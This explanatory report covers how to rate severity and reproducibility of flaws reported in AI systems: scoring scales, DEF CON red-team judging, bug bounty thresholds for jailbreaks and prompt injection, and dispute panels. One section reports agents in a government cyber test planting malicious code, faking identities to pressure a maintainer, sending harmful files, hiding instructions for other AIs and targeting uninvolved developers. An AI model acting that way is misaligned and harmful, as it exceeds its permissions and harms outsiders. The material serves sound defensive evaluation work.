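The severity level can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same, so a rating needs a date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output gives attackers nothing new and the level falls to zero.

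Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty platform for AI systems, takes reports about any developer's models. Longpre and colleagues found that its reporting form has ten fields, nine of them required. Their survey covers only what forms collect, so it doesn't show whether 0DIN considers repeatability when it sets a severity or a reward.

### Scoring the airline's assistant

Applying two of these scales to the airline case shows how much the choice matters. CVSS works best for flaws that an attacker exploits, so this example assumes a dishonest customer who collects false promises to use against the airline. The attack works over the internet, needs no account and does limited damage to the accuracy of the airline's information. CVSS 4.0 scores this attack 6.9. An OWASP example has the same ratings except that the attacker needs an ordinary user account, which lowers the score to 5.3.

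Suppose the assistant can answer questions but can't issue refunds. A plausible rating on the ten factors is 1 for non-determinism, 0.5 each for its use of natural language, incomplete logs and memory within a chat, and 0 for the other six, for a total of 2.5.

| Assumption about the assistant | CVSS 4.0 score | OWASP score | OWASP severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use it | 6.9 | 7.7 | High |
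| Customers must log in | 5.3 | 6.4 | Medium |
| Anyone can use it, and it makes the same false promise every time | 6.9 | 7.4 | High |

An assistant that always makes the false promise scores 7.4, slightly lower than the 7.7 for one that makes it 11.8% of the time, because its behaviour doesn't vary. OWASP advises assessors to ignore differences within a severity band, so on this scale an increase from 11.8% to 100% can't affect anyone's decision, though it should. Requiring customers to log in lowers the severity from "high" to "medium", although it might not prevent any false promises.

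On Microsoft's scale, the same flaw is a content-related issue with no severity rating, because the dishonest customer only gets the assistant to produce misleading text. If the assistant could also pay refunds, and an attacker could redirect another customer's money, Microsoft could rate the flaw "important" or "critical".

Neither result is a mistake, because Microsoft's scale is for security teams and OWASP's is for agents that can do much more than this assistant. But a reporter who writes only "high" leaves the airline to guess which scale she used. She should name the scale and version, and include the ratings behind the score, the success rate and the number of trials.

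### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a flaw whose severity depended far more on the possible harm than on the number of users. AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

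The conditions were unusual. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to test the limits of what the models could do. Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude wrongly that they couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told them not to target outsiders. The public can't buy the models in this configuration, and the institute can't yet say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

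If the runs were independent, the rate would be 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 14%. But they weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left online, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than this interval. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would be misleading, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

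The overall rate also combines seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate and 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

The interval for Mythos 5 is the most doubtful of the three, because its agents were responsible for most of the connected activity.

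Severity depends more here on the harm that one run could do than on whether the rate is 4% or 14%. Malicious code in a widely used project could reach many people who have never heard of the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches.

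### What an outsider can estimate

An outside reporter can usually describe the harm and measure how often the flaw appears, but knows little about how many people are exposed to it. The table shows one way to divide the work in the airline case.

| Quantity | What the customer can provide | What only the airline can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of one occurrence | Her own loss and the price of a typical ticket | Complaints, disputed refunds and payments to other customers |
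| Success rate | The rate on her own prompts | The rate in a random sample of real conversations |
| Exposures | Public figures on passengers or website visits, if there are any | The number of refund conversations and different customers, for each version |
| Deliberate triggering | Her steps, the number of attempts and any blocks | Signs in the logs that other people have tried the same thing |
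| Affected groups | Who would plausibly ask such a question | Customers' countries, languages and types of booking, where privacy law allows |

She should write "exposures unknown" and give a clearly defined rate that the airline can multiply by its own count of exposures. She shouldn't estimate the number of victims from the airline's passenger numbers. An airline might carry a million passengers a month, but she can't know how many of them open the chat, let alone ask about late refunds.

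If the airline rents its model, only the model's developer may know how many other companies use it, and each of those companies would have to test its own product. The airline also can't tell from its logs how many customers believed a false promise, cancelled their plans and never complained, but it could ask a sample of customers.

User records would have helped even less in the UK institute's case. The software maintainer and the two developers whom Mythos 5 mistook for targets weren't users of the system, so a count of users would have missed them all.

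## Judging whether the evidence is enough

Whoever receives a report must accept it, reject it or ask for more evidence. In August 2024, judges at the DEF CON hacker conference faced 200 reports in two days, and they had to change their standard of evidence on the first day. Several AI companies have since published rules for their bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. These rules often require a flaw to be "reproducible" without specifying how many trials would prove it.

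### Two hundred reports in two days

The DEF CON organisers invited hackers to find flaws in the language model OLMo and its filter, WildGuard. The organisers wrote documentation that no model could satisfy, including a claim that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, so that the hackers would have plenty of flaws to find. The 495 participants prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

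A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, did the judging. McGregor and colleagues, who include members of both organisations, list the three criteria that participants received:

- Significance: is the flaw important?
- Evidence: do the data support the claim?
- Consistency: does the behaviour violate the documentation?

They compare judging one report to a small peer review. The panel couldn't fully review 200 reports, so it worked in stages, starting with quick checks and continuing only if a report passed. Most submissions went back to the participant at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common problem was that the participant had shown a single example of a well-known failure rather than a systematic flaw.

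This order makes sense when outputs vary, because a quick rerun of the prompt could easily miss a real flaw, while a judge can decide whether the flaw would matter without running anything.

Unlike most recipients, the panel also had a log of every prompt and output on the event's platform, so a participant who got three failures in 50 attempts couldn't submit only the three. But OLMo is an open model, so a participant could in principle have searched for prompts that caused failures on a private copy and entered only the most effective ones at the event. The log would then give an accurate count for those prompts but wouldn't show how many others the participant had tried without success.

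Complete logs aren't enough to judge whether an output is harmful. The panel found that harmfulness sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, or on a country's laws and customs. It consulted legal experts on some reports and had to look up whether certain chemical formulas were dangerous or illegal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. They suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it and training the model to refuse. For the painkiller chatbot, that would mean blocking questions about children's doses, so parents would no longer get the correct answers either.

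### Why jailbreaks lost the lower award

One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, began by submitting jailbreaks that each had one prompt and one harmful answer. The panel rejected them because a single failure could come from a systematic problem or an unlucky sample. The rejections frustrated him, and other participants were making similar submissions.

On the first day, the panel introduced awards of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. This kept people involved, but it also made jailbreaks worth mass-producing, because anyone who could write ten of them faster than they could prove one systematic flaw would earn the same money for less work. At the end of that day, the panel announced that jailbreaks no longer qualified for the $50 award and would have to show a more general failure to earn $500.

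The change frustrated the security engineer again, because he relied heavily on jailbreaks. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won two $500 awards, plus a $1,000 bonus for the best overall body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid.

McGregor and colleagues believe one participant would have given up without the early $50 awards, and would not have gone on to the larger ones if the standard had stayed low. They recommend that developers design programmes to find systematic violations but also recognise single demonstrations, within limits. One person's experience is weak evidence for a general rule. The large number of low-effort jailbreaks is better evidence, because it shows how a whole group responded to the incentive.

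The account doesn't give a minimum success rate or number of trials for the $500 award. The panel decided case by case, and participants could discuss a rejection in person with the judges or with volunteers who took the participants' side. An online programme with thousands of reporters would need clearer written rules.

The other participant described in detail was a policy researcher, who needed a different kind of evidence. OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting the model's use for legal advice, and the researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, sometimes with errors and invented facts. In response, the panel changed the documentation to exclude that use.

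The panel didn't need a precise failure rate to make its correction in this case. If a model answers nearly every legal question, a few conversations are enough to show that it gives legal advice. Showing that a certain share of its answers are wrong would take a much larger test, with a lawyer to score the answers.

McGregor and colleagues use the case to compare two ways of writing documentation. A developer can allow everything except a list of uses known to be unsafe, or list the supported uses and exclude everything else. The second approach makes it easier to judge whether behaviour violates the documentation, but a developer could misuse it by listing so few uses that most flaws fall outside them. McGregor and colleagues think a combination is probably best.

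### What reproducible 50% of the time means

The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March sets the clearest numerical threshold. It covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text, for example on a web page, makes a user's AI agent do something harmful or leak private information. To qualify, the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

The announcement doesn't say how many trials this takes. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticises the threshold, the programme's fuller rules are less strict than the headline figure. As quoted there, the rules require issues to be "consistently reproducible" but allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact, if the researcher can show that the result is not a "one-off fluke". The quoted passages give no number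 of trials, and neither do two press accounts of the rules, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Suppose a reporter tries an injection ten times and hijacks the agent five times. The report meets OpenAI's 50% threshold if OpenAI goes by the observed rate. But the 95% Wilson interval is 24% to 76%, so the true rate could be far below 50%.

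OpenAI could instead require evidence that the true rate is above 50%. The usual test calculates the probability that a behaviour with a true rate of exactly 50% would occur at least as many times as the reporter observed. In ten trials, there is about a 5.5% chance of eight or more occurrences and about a 1.1% chance of nine or more, so the reporter needs at least nine to meet the 5% significance level.

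| Trials | Successes needed to reject a true rate of 50% or less | Chance of getting that many if the true rate is 60% | Chance if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 80% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | Over 99% |

An injection that works 60% of the time meets the threshold, but a reporter who ran ten trials would fail to prove it about 19 times in 20. Even with 100 trials, the reporter would fail more than a third of the time.

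Judging by the observed rate is much more lenient. An injection with a true rate of 30% gets at least five successes in ten trials about 15% of the time. If the reporter runs five separate series of ten and submits only the best, the chance of meeting the rule rises to about 56%. With no minimum number of trials, a single successful attempt gives an observed rate of 100%.

OpenAI could also apply the same test in reverse, rejecting a report only if the data show that the true rate is below 50%. That would require one success or fewer in ten trials, five or fewer in 20, or 41 or fewer in 100. With two to eight successes in ten trials, the data don't settle the question, and someone has to run more trials.

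A published minimum number of successes would be simpler for reporters. For example, the rule could require at least 10 successes in 20 logged runs, each in a new session. An injection with a true success rate of 60% would pass about 87% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 30% would pass only about 5% of the time. Other minimums would be reasonable too, as long as reporters know the minimum in advance and can't submit only their best series of runs.

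### Proof that doesn't depend on a success rate

OpenAI's bounties for biological risks use a different test. In July 2025, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak prompt to get ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat. A team that needed several prompts to get all ten answers could win $10,000. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the challenge a month later and also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes a later round, for GPT-5.5, with five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and raised the main reward to $50,000.

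These bounties test how many questions a prompt works on, while the 50% rule concerns how often it works. One prompt that gets answers to ten different questions is good evidence of a general weakness, because a lucky answer to one question can't explain it. The test is also strict if each question gets only one attempt. A prompt that works on each question 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time, and one that works half the time would do so about 0.1% of the time.

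The announcements don't limit the number of attempts, and retries can greatly change the result. A prompt that works on only 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once on all ten questions if each can be tried 20 times. A programme that counts successes on a set of questions needs to state the number of attempts just as much as one with a percentage threshold.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also covers jailbreaks that work on a wide range of questions. It offers up to $35,000 for a new technique that "reliably" gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic shares the questions with accepted participants and uses an internal rubric to score the answers for detail and accuracy. The published rules don't define "reliably" by a success rate or a number of trials. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the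 questions and any jailbreaks they find, so outsiders can't check how Anthropic applies the word.

A percentage in a programme's rules can also refer to the content of one answer rather than how often a result repeats. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* tells researchers to try their jailbreaks on five standard tests, which score a single answer and have passing thresholds of 70% or 80%. In the copyright test, for example, the score is how closely the answer matches a passage from the first Harry Potter book, and 80% is a pass. A jailbreak that works only once in 1,000 attempts could therefore still produce an output that passes.

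0DIN takes reproducibility into account in its rewards. According to its *AI Bug Bounty*, flaws that someone can reproduce on a standard model earn $500, and reproducing a flaw on models from different providers is one way to qualify for $2,500. Reproducing a flaw across providers is evidence of how many systems have it, but the success rate on each could still be low.

Some programmes specify which version a flaw must appear on. Microsoft requires a flaw in its Copilot assistant to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, and asks for the conversation ID and reproduction steps. 0DIN requires a flaw to affect the latest generation of a model. This is fair for a programme that pays for flaws that can still be fixed. But a reporter can lose a reward because an update arrived before the programme checked the flaw, even if the flaw harmed people in the meantime.

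Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, published in late 2024, explains that a clear report with a video sometimes isn't enough to reproduce a flaw. When an attempt fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour occurs about once in 100 tries. A behaviour with a 1% rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 tries. Google planned to look for safe ways to collect the technical details needed to reproduce a flaw while protecting users' privacy.

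Google's later rules for AI rewards cover a narrower range of problems. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are outside the programme, though Google still wants to hear about them through other channels. The Effective Altruism Forum essay says Google does reward reports of harmful actions caused by prompt injection. The two accounts are compatible if Google pays for reports of a security breach that an injection causes, but not of an injection that only changes the model's text.

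### The case for a fixed threshold, and against it

With a fixed threshold, reporters can tell before they start writing whether a flaw is likely to qualify. Two reviewers are also more likely to reach the same decision, which matters when money is involved.

The saving in review time can be large. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led to a fix. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, staff would have needed 299 runs per report, or about 42,000 for 140 reports. For behaviours that occur at least half the time, five runs per report, or 700 in total, would give about a 97% chance of seeing each one.

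The main drawback of a 50% threshold is that people may never report rare but serious behaviour. The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls 50% "far too high" and proposes a much lower threshold, or even accepting a single case. Its example is a terrorist group that needs a jailbreak to work only once to get useful help with a weapon.

A prompt injection with a low success rate can still be serious if it reaches many people's agents. One that works 5% of the time would usually fail against a single person, but if an attacker put it on a page that 10,000 people's agents read, it would hijack about 500 of them. The unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test were also serious, although they occurred in only about 8% of runs.

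A threshold can also encourage reporters to make an attack more reliable before they report it. This may help the developer reproduce the attack, but it delays the report and creates a more dangerous attack.

The essay reports that OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. These figures don't show that the threshold is keeping good reports out. OpenAI doesn't publish its rejections, and the most likely explanation, according to the essay, is that the company's systems were already fairly robust.

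Accepting any single case would bring back the problem that DEF CON's judges had on the first day. It would be better for companies to decide separately whether to pay for a report and whether to investigate it. A company can reserve its standard reward for attacks that work half the time and still read a report of one that works 5% of the time. OpenAI's exception for high-impact exploits partly does this, and it would be more useful if the company explained how to rule out a fluke. For example, three successes in 60 logged runs have a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 14%. The whole interval is far below 50%, but the result is still good evidence that the behaviour recurs.

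### Who should run the trials

Any standard based on rates is harder for outsiders to meet than for companies. If one run of an agent takes five minutes, 100 runs take more than eight hours. The reporter may also have to pay for the runs, and a service could suspend an account that keeps attacking it. A rule that requires 59 successes in 100 trials would favour professional testers over the people most likely to find a flaw by accident.

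Experience at DEF CON suggests that reporters can do a fair amount by hand. Participants could send test data automatically through an API, and the organisers expected them to use the simpler visual interface mainly as a warm-up. Most of the reports the panel accepted still relied on the interface, because it was much less work. But participants also had free access to the system and the equivalent of a help desk in the room.

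Recipients can take on much of the remaining work. 0DIN's team tries to validate submissions within two weeks, and lets researchers send a short summary first to check whether a flaw is in scope. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current safeguards, so they don't have to pay for the runs, though the runs still take time.

The recipient of a report can use logs to determine whether the conversation took place. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a reporter can type "/id" to get the conversation's identifier, as Microsoft explains, and then click the "thumbs down" button to report the chat. A matching log entry would show that the reporter hadn't edited the conversation. It wouldn't show how often the failure occurs, but the recipient could search for similar conversations and count the failures among them.

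In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed verifying reports automatically. A reporter would submit the inputs and offending outputs in a structured form, and software would check whether the behaviour occurs. They expected this to save developers money and to help with systems that change from day to day.

If a system's outputs vary, the software would have to run each example many times. It could start with 29 runs, which have a 95% chance of showing a behaviour that occurs in at least 10% of runs. If the behaviour appeared, the software could do a fixed number of new runs to estimate the rate. If it didn't, the software should record "0 of 29" and the version it tested, and leave the report open in case the behaviour is rarer.

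Automated verification has limits. Someone has to check the judge that scores the outputs, and some material is illegal or too dangerous to generate again. Tests of agents also need a safe copy of the websites and accounts involved, or the verification could repeat the harm. If the developer runs the software, the reporter still has to trust the developer's result.

### An independent panel for disputes

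Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel to deal with this lack of trust. They argue that a developer shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a flaw exists, especially when nobody else has the data to check.

Under their proposal, a reporter could appeal any rejection by the developer to the panel. If the developer claims that a fair sample would show no violation, the panel can ask for the data behind that claim. The panel and the developer then consider whether the data are too sensitive to show to the reporter. If the data don't refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw, and the developer has to start dealing with it.

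The airline example shows what the panel could contribute. Suppose the customer reports that the assistant makes false promises in 11.8% of conversations about late refunds. The airline rejects the report because its own sample of 500 refund conversations contained 30 false promises, or 6%. The customer measured only conversations about late refunds, while the airline measured refund conversations of all kinds, so neither has made a mistake. If 40% of refund conversations are ordinary late requests like the customer's, the airline's sample contains about 200 of them. If all 30 false promises came from those 200, the rate for late requests is 15%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 21%. The airline's data would then support the customer's report, but only someone with access to the 500 conversations could find this out.

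The panel could also consider uses that the developer didn't plan for. If a use is common enough, the panel would assess how severe and widespread the harm is, consult the developer about technical constraints, and then recommend a response. It could suggest temporary protections or a change to the documentation, or decide that the public should know about the problem even though it is formally out of scope.

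The idea has precedents. In the CVE system, a higher authority can settle disputes about software vulnerabilities, and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne have their own appeal or mediation procedures. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that judging the evidence behind a developer's rejection goes further than the usual CVE process. They expect reporters and developers to settle most cases directly, which would keep the panel's workload light. They suggest that expert groups set up for AI audits could serve as panels.

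The proposal doesn't say who would pay the panel or what it could do if a developer refused to hand over data or ignored a decision. The DEF CON event doesn't settle these questions either. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to mediate disputes there, but McGregor and colleagues report that the developer's own panel made the decisions, with volunteers helping participants argue their side. That may work well when the developer wants to find flaws and has little money at stake, but a company facing lawsuits or a costly fix has more reason to reject a valid report.

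### A staged standard

One threshold has to work for several decisions that need different evidence. The standard below combines the DEF CON awards, the current bounty rules and the 2024 proposal. No organisation has adopted it in this form.

| Evidence | What it justifies | What it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|
| One complete, logged case of behaviour that could cause severe harm | The recipient opens an inquiry, retrieves its logs and runs more trials | A claim about how often the behaviour occurs |
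| A rate on a defined set of inputs, with an interval and all the outputs | A claim of systematic failure, if the whole interval is above the rate that the documentation or known error rate allows | A claim about other inputs or products |
| Rates for two versions, measured with the same inputs and scoring rule, with an interval for the difference | A claim that one version is better or worse | A claim about what caused the change |

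The one dangerous answer the parent received about a painkiller would be enough to open an inquiry, because a wrong dose could seriously injure a child. The parent wouldn't have to run more trials. The developer could find the conversation in its logs, repeat the question a few hundred times and ask about other medicines.

The first false promise made to the airline customer is less urgent. The airline should keep the report and correct the customer's case, but it could reasonably wait for an estimate of how often the error happens, or for similar complaints, before starting a larger investigation.

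Whether her later test proves a systematic failure depends on the allowed error rate. Suppose the airline had promised that no more than 5% of answers about late refunds would be wrong. Her corrected rate of 11.8% is higher, but its interval of 1% to 26% includes 5%, so her evidence isn't enough on its own. The airline's sample would be enough, because its whole interval, 11% to 21%, is above 5%. Under this standard, her result should lead the airline to check its own data rather than close the report.

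If the developer publishes no allowed failure rate, the recipient and reporter have to agree on one, or ask a panel to set one based on comparable products. They should do this before looking at the results, because otherwise the recipient would be tempted to pick a figure just above the rate the reporter found.

Her retest after the update meets the third requirement. The paired interval puts the drop in flagged answers at about 4 to 16 percentage points, which supports a claim that the newer version gets fewer flags. She can extend the claim to false promises if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions.

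Without limits, the first stage will be flooded with single jailbreaks, as DEF CON's $50 award was. A recipient could group reports of the same known technique into one inquiry and give priority to new kinds of failure. It should judge severity by the harm one occurrence could do, because the failure rate is still unknown. When reporters and recipients disagree about severity, a panel could settle the dispute without waiting for a large test.
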